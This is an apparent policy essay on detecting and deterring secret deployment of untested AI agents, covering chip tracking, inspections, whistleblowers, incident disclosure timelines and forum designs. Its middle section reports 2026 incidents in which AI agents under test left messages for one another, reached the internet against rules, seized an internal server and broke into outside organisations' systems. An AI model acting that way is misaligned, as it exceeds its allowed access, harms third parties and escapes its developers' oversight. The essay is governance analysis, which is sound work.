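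Computer chips are a better candidate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) bases its case for a nuclear-style regime on the huge, expensive and visible data centres that developers use to train frontier models. Belfield writes that one training run could need five gigawatts by 2030, about as much electricity as a city of a million people uses. The supply chain is also narrow. For many of the steps in making advanced chips, only one to three companies can do the work, whereas each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

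Belfield proposes an international agency that would monitor how each country regulates frontier AI. Only countries with a certified regulatory system could import the most advanced chips. In his scheme, data centres are the equivalent of declared nuclear sites, and auditors would look for secret training runs. He acknowledges that the case for the agency would weaken if developers learned to train powerful models with much less computing power, or to spread the work across many small sites. A hidden AI site could then be as hard to find as a biological weapons laboratory.

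Even if Belfield's system worked perfectly, it would not expose the 1 March deal. Firm A and Firm B trained their agents long ago, perhaps with all the required permits, and the dangerous step is deploying them too soon. An auditor counting chips at a data centre could see that the chips were in use, but not whether anyone had finished the tests. Belfield also wants risky models to need government approval before release, but in this example the governments are parties to the deal.

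Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) rejects the comparison more firmly. It classifies 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell their military uses from their civilian ones, and by how widely armies and businesses use them. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But the technology has few uses, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from the country's nuclear plants, though they raised no wider military objection.

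AI has both of the features that make arms control hardest. The same model may help a hospital or plan an attack, and much other military and commercial work may depend on it. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone", along with drones and cyber weapons, where inspectors must see a lot to detect cheating but governments can't risk showing them that much. Agreements failed for almost every technology in this zone. Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control military AI to face "insurmountable challenges".

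This judgment about AI is a forecast about military uses, not one of their 24 cases. Belfield mostly discusses how to regulate the training of a few very large models. The two positions are compatible because a government might let inspectors confirm the size of a data centre but refuse to let them see what its army does with the models trained there.

It is less clear who the inspector would be. AI security institutes have some of the skills, and several developers have promised to let outside evaluators work on their premises. But most of what they would inspect belongs to private companies, whereas most of the warheads and tanks belonged to governments. International inspectors already work in private plants under the chemical weapons treaty. But the chemical industry pressed for limits on inspections to protect its trade secrets, and the treaty requires inspectors to keep what they learn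 confidential.

AI systems can also change faster than earlier weapons. A spy who saw a half-built battleship could be fairly sure it wouldn't sail within a month. A developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools within days of a test, and the inspector's report would no longer describe the current system. The gap in the chemical treaty's list kept Novichok out of routine declarations for years after chemists invented it. A list of dangerous AI abilities, or a threshold based on computing power, could go out of date much sooner.

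Coe and Vaynman's problem would be severe for the agents in the 1 March example, which find and exploit flaws in software. Suppose Countries A and B wanted to replace their deal with a promise to finish the tests and let each other check. Firm A's test records would list the flaws its agent had found, perhaps including some in Country A's power stations. Country B's inspectors would need to see enough of these records to know the tests were real, but what they saw could help them plan an attack. A neutral inspector would avoid this risk if both governments trusted it, but Saddam's experience with the CIA gives them a reason not to.

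Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments concentrate on behaviour instead of trying to limit what others possess. Countries A and B could promise that their agents would never enter each other's hospital networks, and judge compliance by whether any did, without either country opening its laboratories. They admit that a government could respond only after the damage was done. This approach also wouldn't reveal an agent that was dangerous but had not yet caused harm.

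Bucknall and colleagues think that rivals could safely work together on some parts of AI safety. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons. AI safety research is often harder to separate from sensitive information, because a technique that makes a model obey its developer may also make it more useful, and testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon may involve national secrets. Bucknall and colleagues consider research on verification methods among the more suitable subjects for cooperation. American and Soviet scientists worked together on such methods in 1988, when each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Their governments ratified the treaties that depended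 on the measurements two years later.

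## Would a risky deployment kept out of view come to light?

A risky deployment would probably come to light if it harmed someone who noticed. If nobody noticed harm, outsiders would mostly depend on the developer, or someone who worked there, to tell them. In 2026, AI agents broke into several organisations' systems while the agents' developers were testing or training them. Of the four victims whose reaction is on record, only Hugging Face had detected the intrusion on its own.

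### The 2026 incidents

Three disclosures give enough dates to compare. In July OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. In June another OpenAI agent, which was researching medical spending, got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. From April onwards, Anthropic's Claude models got into three organisations' systems during security exercises. The figures in brackets are the number of days since an agent first got in.

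| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Three organisations entered by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent got in | 11–13 July | 19 June | April for the earliest |
| Developer knew | 19–20 July (8–9) | By 12 August (54) | 24 July (85–114) |
| Developer told the victim | 20 July (9) | 10 September (83) | 27 July (88–117) |
| Public learned | 16 July of the attack (5), 21 July whose agents they were (10) | 24 September (97) | 30 July (91–120) |
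| Who revealed it | The victim, then the developer | The Australian government | The developer |

The Hugging Face dates come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The Claude dates come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which gives only the month of the earliest cases, so the delays are given as ranges. Most of the Medicare dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which is based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November.

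Hugging Face found and stopped the intruder, told the police and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its network three days after that post. It says its security team discovered the activity internally, but according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis. At the very least, the post gave OpenAI's investigators something to compare their evidence with.

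Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs much earlier. In late May a team noticed agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June an alarm led staff to more of this activity, and they decided the test could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of an internal software server. They made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. OpenAI concedes that some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response. People inside the company had had important evidence for about six weeks, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood what it meant.

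Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's announcement. It searched 141,006 test runs and found all three incidents by the end of the second day. The first two organisations it reached had noticed nothing. Anthropic says real internet access was left open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that ran the exercises, and that both companies thought it was closed. So one victim's decision to publish may have led, within two weeks, to the discovery of break-ins that had gone unnoticed since April.

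The Medicare breach took much longer than the others to become public after the developer knew about it. OpenAI took 54 days to record the breach and at least another 29 to tell anyone in Australia, and the Australian government took 14 more to tell the public. OpenAI's notice was an email about a "security vulnerability", sent to an inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Nobody read it for a day and a half. Staff rated the incident "low" in impact, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it only on 19 September, 92 days after the breach.

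The harm seems to have been small. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it found no evidence of access to patient records. This may partly explain the slowness, since a company reviewing billions of runs could reasonably deal with the worst cases first. But Australia's government could not judge the harm for itself until OpenAI told it there was something to investigate.

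The tabled messages also show something close to secret coordination. On 18 September, a minister's staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government did. The agency's head of information security replied that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without the government's consent. A respectable reason for waiting was that technicians were still checking the logs and repairing the code. However, the agency had taken the portal offline three days earlier, so attackers could no longer have used an announcement to break into it. It is unclear whether OpenAI agreed, and the public found out within a week anyway. The messages became public because Senator Fatima Payman asked for them.

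### What the table leaves out

The table includes only cases that came to light, so it can't show how many did not. If an agent breaks into a system but the victim doesn't notice and the developer never searches its logs, the case won't be recorded. The table probably also understates how long cases take to come to light, because it leaves out those still undiscovered. A break-in from June 2026 that is discovered in 2028 will have a delay of about two years, but it is missing from the table for now.

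The developers in these cases also had little reason to keep quiet. OpenAI and Anthropic describe the break-ins as unintended, and once the companies found them, they had to warn the victims so that the victims could repair the damage. The longest delay in the Claude cases came before Anthropic knew about the break-ins. Under the 1 March deal, Firm A and Firm B would know from the first day that they were using untested agents, and would be trying to hide it. If the agents then worked as intended, there would be no victim to notice them.

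A company that discloses something can still control how much it reveals. OpenAI (2026) first described the more capable of the two models involved as "pre-release", which suggested a coming product. A week later it explained that the model was a research prototype it had never planned to release. On 24 July neither company had published the exact date of the attack, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), and OpenAI's president had avoided reporters' questions the day before. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relayed a newspaper's estimate of the delay, which OpenAI's later report puts at nine days. Outsiders had to wait another month after the estimate for a full dated account.

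### Did any international forum help?

No international forum seems to have helped uncover any of these incidents. When delegates met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the UN's Global Dialogue, Claude had already been inside at least one organisation's systems and OpenAI's agent had been inside the Medicare portal. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had discovered its incident yet, so their representatives could not have told the meeting. The only incident known at the time was the trouble on OpenAI's internal server, which some of its staff knew about.

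Private meetings did not bring the Medicare breach to light either. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, travelled to California in early September to meet Sam Altman and other executives, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach weeks earlier, though Altman may not have known about it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later complained that Australia had received no notice of any kind before 10 September.

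The UN General Assembly played a part in the announcement of the breach but not in its discovery. Albanese was in New York for the Assembly when he revealed the breach, according to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), and he raised it in his speech there. The meeting gave him a large audience and a chance to confront Altman, and it may have hastened the announcement. Three days before he told the public, when his government already knew about the breach, Australia had joined more than 20 other countries on the sidelines of the Assembly in calling for control of frontier AI models. A government can therefore support openness at a forum while it is still deciding when to reveal an incident of its own.

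The OECD, which runs the G7's questionnaire, also keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the Claude cases, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated a month after Anthropic's own account. A monitor like this helps people compare incidents once they are known, but it depends on somebody else to reveal them.

### Why internal use is harder to see

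When a developer releases a model publicly, thousands of outsiders can test it. They can find its weaknesses, compare it with the developer's claims and ask why a safety document is missing, as they did with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the developer uses the model only internally, outsiders may not even know its name. CyberScoop reported that only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

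In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, predicted that developers would use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else had them. They wrote that governance of this internal use "appears absent". They worried especially that a company might use an untrustworthy system for AI research, where it could influence the design of its successors, and that a company might gain a great deal of power without anyone outside noticing. Some laws now require reports on internal use, but outsiders still see far less of it than of released products.

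Internal use can also be riskier than public use. Developers sometimes switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do at its worst, as they did in the Hugging Face and Claude tests. Both OpenAI and Anthropic say that the protections on their public products would have caught or blocked what their agents did. Developers have a good reason to test this way, because they can't design protections against abilities they never see. But it means the public version of a model may behave much better than the internal one.

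Estimates of how long a capability exists before the public hears of it are rough. Kokotajlo guesses three to nine months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it about seven months later, in March 2023. For the last five weeks of that period, Microsoft used GPT-4 in its Bing chatbot without telling users. But one well-known model can't establish a typical delay, and competition may since have led companies to announce sooner.

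Agents running on OpenAI's research prototype were already active in late June, and the public learned of the prototype on 21 July, less than four weeks later. But OpenAI had never planned to release it, and without the break-in it might have stayed unknown indefinitely. Estimates of the usual delay before disclosure would then have left it out.

### What could detect a hidden deployment?

Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, have examined how governments could check whether anyone was breaking such a halt. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible measures and warns that some are not ready for use and others may prove undesirable. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, looks at how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI at all. Both are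 mainly concerned with stopping the creation of dangerous models. Whether anyone could detect the risky use of a finished model is a different question, and the same sources of evidence do not serve both equally well:

| Source | Large secret training run | Risky use of a finished model | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips and data centres | Likely to help, for now | Little help | Counting chips partly, checking what they do mostly not |
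| National intelligence | May find it | May find it by luck or close watching | Yes, for the few states that have it |
| Inspections of declared sites | Only at those sites | Could find missing tests | No international body has the power |
| Evaluators inside companies | Could see it in that company | Could see it if given access | Could begin now, on agreed terms |
| Whistleblowers | Likelier the more people know | Could expose the deal itself | Yes, though legal protection varies |

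These ratings are judgements drawn from the two papers and the 2026 incidents. Nobody has tested most of these methods on a hidden AI project.

### Chips and data centres

Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised AI chips. Most of the world's AI chips, measured by performance, are in relatively few large data centres. Cooperating governments could therefore roughly track who has enough chips for a big training run. They would miss smuggled chips, and might miss chips in military data centres, which governments may refuse to open to rivals.

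This method is also likely to get weaker. Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer chips, and Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, in two years it would take about 11,000 at the slowest of these rates, which is still a large data centre, and fewer than 30 at the fastest. No government could keep track of every group of 30 chips.

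Once a model exists, a few chips are enough to run it. A company that wanted thousands of copies working at once would need many more, but it could use the same machines that serve its customers. Someone watching from outside would see a busy data centre whether it was serving customers or running those copies. Barnett concludes that containing a dangerous model after training would be much harder than preventing the training, partly because nobody could prove to a rival government that every copy was gone.

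Researchers have also proposed monitoring chips, for example to check that they run only approved models. This could in principle reveal the two agents in the 1 March deal, but only if the methods withstood tampering and rival governments trusted the results. Even then, checking against an approved list would not reveal the agents if the governments that kept the list had agreed to add them early.

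### Intelligence and inspections

Intelligence services can already intercept messages, follow payments and recruit informants. Scher suggests watching for unusual hiring and for rented chips. Few people can push frontier AI forward, perhaps tens of thousands, and Barnett thinks a government might find it hard to move leading researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing.

However, Scher believes AI research is harder to detect than earlier secret weapons programmes, because only its chips and data centres have a notable physical footprint. He cites a finding that about half of the technical innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight advanced chips to develop. He considers a set of machines that small "effectively undetectable".

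Finding out about the 1 March deal would depend more on reading the right emails than on watching buildings. A foreign intelligence service that found out would probably keep quiet to protect its source.

Inspectors at a declared site would benefit from the detailed records that AI companies keep, as the 2026 incidents show. OpenAI reconstructed its agents' actions day by day, more than a month after the event. Anthropic searched its records in July and found break-ins from April. If Firm A had skipped four months of tests, the results would probably be missing from its files, and an inspector would know to ask for them.

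OpenAI's review covered "billions" of runs, though, so inspectors would need software to search the records. To protect trade secrets, Scher proposes letting an AI system read a company's code and records and tell the inspectors only whether it has found a violation. He says inspectors can't yet be sure that the system would see everything it should, or that no one could trick it into missing a violation. He also suggests interviews with staff, and search warrants that an international judge would approve. Governments already know how to do both, but they would first have to agree to let foreigners do so inside their most valuable companies. The chemical weapons treaty gives its members a similar power, which none has ever used.

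### Evaluators inside the company

An inspector who visits once a year would probably miss a three-week deployment. Evaluators who worked in the building would have a better chance of noticing it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher would place auditors in AI companies in much the same way. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let in outside evaluators, so such placements could begin without a treaty.

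An outside evaluator might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. One might have objected on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff let the test continue, but those staff were security specialists and they misjudged the same evidence an evaluator would have seen. In the Claude cases, an outside firm ran the exercises and overlooked the break-ins for as long as Anthropic did. Outsiders therefore need time to read the records, and they need to be asked to look for problems.

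The company also decides what invited reviewers may examine. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse its agents' behaviour at Hugging Face. They published 91 pages, but OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the May messages, the June alarm and the 5 July discovery. OpenAI described these in its own report, but no outsider has checked its account of the most awkward decisions. Anthropic said it was discussing a broader review with METR that would include every transcript of its incidents.

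The American nuclear inspectors work for a regulator that can shut down a plant. An AI evaluator has access only with the company's permission and, like the auditors in the White House accord, may not be free to report a problem to anyone outside the company.

### Whistleblowers

Scher ranks whistleblowers first among ways to find secret projects. They can reveal what a data centre or a test record may not, including who agreed to what and why. Governments could set up safe channels for them now. Scher's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's scheme, which gives people who report financial wrongdoing 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests asylum for informants and their families, and regular signed statements from at least five employees in different divisions that no banned research is under way. With these statements,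 an employee who might have stayed silent about banned research would have to lie in writing to hide it.

The chance that somebody talks depends heavily on how many people know. If n people know a secret and each has the same independent chance p of revealing it within a year, the chance that it comes out is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose p, the chance that any one person who knows the secret talks within a year, is 1%. If 10 people know, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of them talks within the year. With 100 people the chance is 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%. A large training project might involve hundreds of staff, while a decision to use a finished agent before its tests were complete might involve a dozen. As AI systems take over more of the research, even large projects may need fewer people.

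The formula is too optimistic in some ways. People who share a secret also share an employer, a lawyer and often a belief that the project is worthwhile, so they may all stay silent for the same reason. They may also fail to understand what they have seen, as OpenAI's staff did in June. And a whistleblower without documents may struggle to get anyone to listen, since the public has heard many exaggerated claims about AI.

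### The gene-edited babies

Something similar happened in biology in 2018. He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, edited the genes of human embryos to try to make the children resistant to HIV. Twin girls were born that autumn. Most experts considered the technique far too risky to use on a pregnancy, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

Several scientists knew about He Jiankui's gene-editing work beforehand, including some at leading American universities. A few had urged him not to do it. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate, learned of the pregnancy by email in April and objected to it, but remained an adviser to He's company. None of them alerted the public. They had learned of the work in confidence and had no obvious body to tell. If each had been as likely to speak up as an independent stranger, the secret might well have come out before the birth.

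The news broke on 25 November, two days before an international summit on genome editing opened in Hong Kong. He was due to speak there and had already prepared videos announcing the birth. The summit gave him an audience and other scientists a chance to question him in public, so it probably brought out details sooner. But he wanted the world to know what he had done and expected admiration for it, whereas Firm A and Firm B would not want to publicize their unfinished tests.

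The story came out through a journalist at MIT Technology Review, not through the summit. The journalist had found the project's documents in a Chinese register of clinical trials, where He's team had entered the project a few weeks earlier. There is no international register of AI systems in internal use, so a journalist who suspected the 1 March deal would have nowhere similar to look.

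## What would a forum need in order to reduce secret coordination?

A forum will reduce secret coordination only if it makes a hidden deal a bad bet for the people thinking of making one. Suppose a party gains B from the deal, loses L if outsiders learn of it, and expects them to learn of it with probability p. It goes ahead when

B > p × L

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a secret deal would bring a party a benefit (B) of 10, and that exposure would bring a loss (L) of 40. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the expected loss is 4 and the deal is worth making. A new forum that doubles the chance to 20% raises the expected loss to 8, which is still less than 10, so the party still makes the deal. At 30%, the expected loss is 12 and the party stays out. Governments could therefore spend years improving a forum without preventing this deal, until the chance of exposure passed 25%.

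Openness may also make hiding more valuable. If every other developer publishes its test results, a firm with a secret agent knows what its rivals can do, while they know nothing about the agent. Suppose this raises B to 14. The chance of exposure must then exceed 35% to deter the deal, so a forum that had reached 30% would no longer be enough.

Several checks can reach the threshold together. If each independent check has a 10% chance of exposing a deal, three have a combined chance of 27%, and five have a combined chance of 41%. Heavier penalties can also make up for weak detection. If the chance of exposure is only 20%, any loss above 50 will deter a party that stands to gain 10.

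Another method, used by competition authorities in the United States and the European Union, is to give immunity to the first cartel member that confesses. If a forum's members did the same, Firm A would have to worry that Firm B might confess first, as well as that journalists might expose them.

The formula describes only one party, but the 1 March deal has four, each expecting different gains and losses. A government that can classify the evidence may put its chance of exposure at 5%, while a firm with thousands of employees may put it at 30%. The deal needs all four, so a forum might have to deter only the party most worried about exposure, unless that party is a firm and a ministry offers to pay its fines.

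The formula also assumes that a party keeps its gain after exposure. If exposure came before 1 March and stopped the deal, the party would lose the gain too, and the threshold in the first example would fall from 25% to 20%. A check that works before deployment can therefore be somewhat weaker than one that works afterwards.

A forum that made every private exchange riskier would also discourage useful ones, such as warnings between firms about flaws.

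### Four designs

Four proposals show how much the designs differ. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposes reforming the existing summits. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes "Plan A", a deal in which the United States and China slow AI development and open it to public view. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Belfield proposed an international agency modelled on nuclear safeguards.

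| Design | Who reports, and what | To whom | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-track summit | Governments and leading developers, on their summit promises | Interim meetings and the next summit | Nobody with a power to inspect | Embarrassment |
| Plan A | Developers, on nearly all their research | The public | American and Chinese auditors, and anyone who reads the records | Bargaining, and as a last resort the destruction of computers |
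| Draft treaty | Owners of AI chips, and developers planning medium-sized training runs | A coalition led by the United States and China | Inspectors, intelligence services and whistleblowers | Sanctions, then other ways of disrupting the project |
| International AI agency | Developers, on training runs, security, data centres and tests | Their own governments, which the agency monitors | National regulators, auditors and the agency | Loss of access to advanced chips |

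### A better summit

Velasco and colleagues' design would be the easiest to adopt. One track, for countries with advanced AI and the leading developers, would always deal with the most capable systems, and a second would let a wider group discuss the public benefits of AI. This division would stop each host from changing the main subject, as hosts have done since Bletchley Park. Ministers and technical staff would also meet between summits to follow up earlier promises, and a small permanent staff would stay on from one host to the next. Such a staff could have told the Paris summit which companies had kept the promise they made in Seoul.

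None of the memo's six recommendations creates an inspector or a penalty, so the design would add little to p or L. It would also give the parties to the 1 March deal considerable influence. Countries A and B would belong to the first track, whose members would choose the hosts and run the committee that sets its agenda. Firms A and B would also attend. If nobody on the committee wanted to discuss unfinished tests, the subject might never come up.

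### Publishing almost everything

The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, goes much further in Plan A. Axios's *First look* (2026) reported on 9 July that the plan would delay superintelligence to 2040. The United States and China would move almost all AI chips into licensed data centres open to each other's auditors. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a writer who helped with the text, cites an estimate that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Other countries would follow the rules and share the benefits, but would have little say.

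The project's *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* compares several levels of openness. Under the preferred level, "total research transparency", developers would do their research in special data centres that log everything. One database would hold model weights and other sensitive material that no human could view directly. Another would hold the code, the instructions given to models and the models' written reasoning, and anyone could request material from it. Anything that left the building would go into a public record. The public could also buy time on the machines to run their own experiments.

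The data centre would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second to keep anyone from smuggling out the weights. Someone could still copy out a one-terabyte model in about 12 days at that rate, so the scheme also relies on people noticing what is in the public record.

A less open version would keep the research inside a guarded site and release only redacted reports that both the American and Chinese sides had approved. If Countries A and B were the two sides, this would suit the parties to the 1 March deal very well. The strictest version would stop researchers and auditors from leaving the site or sending information out, so the public would have to trust whoever was inside.

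The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* very roughly estimates that about 67% of new research methods would leak to secret projects under total transparency, 47% under the redacted version and 14% under the strictest version. It defends accepting these leaks by arguing that bad regulation is a greater danger than secret projects, and that outside experts would catch mistakes that a few officials would miss.

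Experience with today's audits supports that last point. An evaluator at METR, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes a recent study of whether AI companies could lose control of their models. METR had to justify every question in advance. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people can't read, and the four participating companies said they did not use such designs. But it could not ask them to describe their training in detail. A friend of the evaluator compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door. The companies could also redact what they had shared, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss all of it.

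Of the four designs, total transparency would be most likely to reveal skipped tests, because a rival's engineers could look for the results themselves. But the test records for the agents in this example would list unrepaired flaws in real computer networks, so the records would probably have to go into the closed database. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* also says that companies unable to hide their results might avoid safety research that could embarrass them. It says that openness would stop governments from hiding secret loyalties in AI models unless the American and Chinese governments colluded to keep secrets from everyone else.

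### Who decides, and would anyone sign?

Plan A gives less detail about what happens after somebody finds a problem. In its scenario, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 how to make an AI system that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators are content with this, but American regulators want a ban. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until they reach a bargain.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that an agreement is supposed to limit this kind of bargaining, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedures are meant to do. Under Plan A, each country could cripple the other's AI industry by sacrificing its own, and the essay doubts that either would accept this without knowing how they would settle smaller disagreements. One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better idea, and that openness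 would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise case by case.

That reply is reasonable for disputes between rivals, because each has a motive to complain, but it works badly when the two most powerful members are on the same side. If Countries A and B decided by telephone whether Firm A had committed a breach, they would clear it even after a reader of the public records found that it had skipped its tests.

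Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that the United States and China would sign an agreement. China would be attracted by access to American research and time to catch up, and Washington would probably refuse to offer them for the same reason. He also thinks the plan gives each country the other's strengths, with the United States suddenly commanding its industry as China does and China becoming as open to auditors as the United States.

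Plan A is hardly more optimistic. According to Friedman, it gives individual estimates of between 3% and 15% for the chance of it happening, and a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. Plan A calls itself a recommendation, so low odds don't refute it, but to reduce secret deals soon, a government needs something less demanding. Friedman would start with narrow duties, limited inspections, concessions that either side can reverse, and an outside body to settle disputes.

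### Limits on training and on chips

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 (a trillion trillion) calculations. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used about 20 times that many, by Belfield's figures. Runs above a hundredth of the limit would need approval and monitoring. The treaty would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

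If this treaty had been in force early enough, Firms A and B probably could not have trained their agents. It would do much less about agents that already existed, because it lets people keep using current AI systems. The United States and China would be the first members of the council in charge of it, which creates the same problem as in Plan A if those two countries are the ones hiding something.

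Scher and colleagues say there is no political will for the full treaty yet, so they propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. These early stages are close to what a forum could do now, and they would be worth having even if governments never reached the later ones. An incident report, for example, is useful whether or not a training ban follows.

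Belfield's proposal would build on national rules. A developer would first tell its government about a planned large training run, and later have to show that the run was acceptably safe. Auditors of large data centres would receive anonymous reports on how customers were using the chips. They might also send a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A late answer may mean that the chip is busy with an undeclared run, but it would not reveal anything about the work itself.

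His international agency would grow out of the security institutes' network, develop its standards through the AI summits, and only later monitor compliance and try out audits. Losing access to advanced chips would be a real penalty, which the summits have never had. To detect the 1 March deal, however, the agency would have to check each government's decisions to approve particular models, because Country A could have excellent rules and still approve, without proper scrutiny, one agent that its defence ministry wanted.

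### What to report, to whom and how fast

A forum that covered only public releases would miss both agents if they stayed inside the firms and ministries. Plan A puts AI systems that do AI research in its strictest category, although these are mostly for internal use. IFP, an American think tank, wants companies to publish how far they have automated their own research, partly because automation could widen the gap between the models they use and the ones the public can see. Reporting every internal experiment would overwhelm readers. A workable rule might cover systems that are more capable than anything the developer has released, and any agent that can access outside computers with its safeguards switched off.

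Not all of this should be public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* distinguishes between voluntary warnings, which companies exchange continually, and formal reports, which a company owes to an authority after a serious event. It argues that companies will share less if warning a rival automatically creates a duty to report. The Forum represents the companies that would have to report, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the calculation at the start of this section supports the argument.

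A forum could share information at three levels. The public would learn which systems were in use and whether their tests were complete. Security institutes would also get the test results, the unfixed flaws and each firm's planned release dates, which firms should not show each other. Firms could exchange technical warnings directly. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement already lets its members use what they learn only for listed safety purposes, such as improving their defences. An outside lawyer could sit in on the exchanges to make sure nobody discussed release dates.

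A forum would need one deadline for reporting incidents and another for searching the records after any test in which an agent could have reached the internet. If the reporting deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, a developer that never searches its records can't miss it. OpenAI took 54 days to record the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal, and a reporting deadline would not have started until the end of that period.

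The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports, because companies need time to find the cause. A developer could send a brief notice within a day or two and the full explanation later. The notice would cover only what had happened, who might be affected and what the developer didn't yet know.

### A register of agreements

The four designs concentrate on chips, research and tests. A forum meant to reduce secret coordination would also have to collect information about the coordination itself. Its members could require developers and governments to register any agreement between them about when to deploy a frontier system, how to test it, who will receive it or what to tell the public.

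Past registers failed when officials could avoid them by wording an agreement differently, so a forum's register would have to cover unsigned and non-binding understandings, as well as agreements between companies. It would also need a sealed section, because a government may have good reasons to hide how it will use an agent. The government could still publish the names of the parties, the general subject and the agreement's end date.

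The register would make hiding a deal an offence in itself, even though people who are hiding one won't register it, so prosecutors would not have to prove that the agent was dangerous. An engineer with doubts may be unsure whether three missing tests matter, but could easily check whether the agreement with the ministry is in the register. Company lawyers would have to check this too before they approved a contract.

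Companies might register everything, even contracts for office software, until nobody could find the important entries. Limiting the duty to frontier systems and those four subjects would help. Honest agreements to slow down would also go into the register, so competition authorities could see their terms.

### Staff, whistleblowers and the way out

The forum would need staff to read all this material. Velasco and colleagues suggest a small permanent unit alongside a team that each host appoints. That may be enough to keep track of promises, but not to examine test records. For comparison, IFP wants Congress to give the American security institute at least $84 million a year. The forum could borrow staff from national institutes, though those staff should not examine their own country's companies.

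Many countries would have few established reporting arrangements for a forum to use. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a China-based organisation with Chinese and foreign contributors, assessed 24 countries using information available by the end of August. It found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

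The staff would also need to be able to act when powerful members objected. If publishing a finding required a vote in favour, Countries A and B could quietly persuade enough other members to block it. A forum could instead borrow the chemical weapons treaty's rule for challenge inspections and let the staff publish unless three-quarters of the members voted to stop them. The staff might announce, for example, that they had asked Firm A for its test results and not received them. They would not have to rule on Firm A's guilt, so the members would have less to dispute.

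Whistleblowers would need protection from their own governments as well as their employers, because the 1 March deal involves both. The forum could accept reports directly, but it could not stop a member from prosecuting an official who revealed classified information. Members would have to change their laws, for example by letting officials report secret coordination to a parliamentary committee with security clearance.

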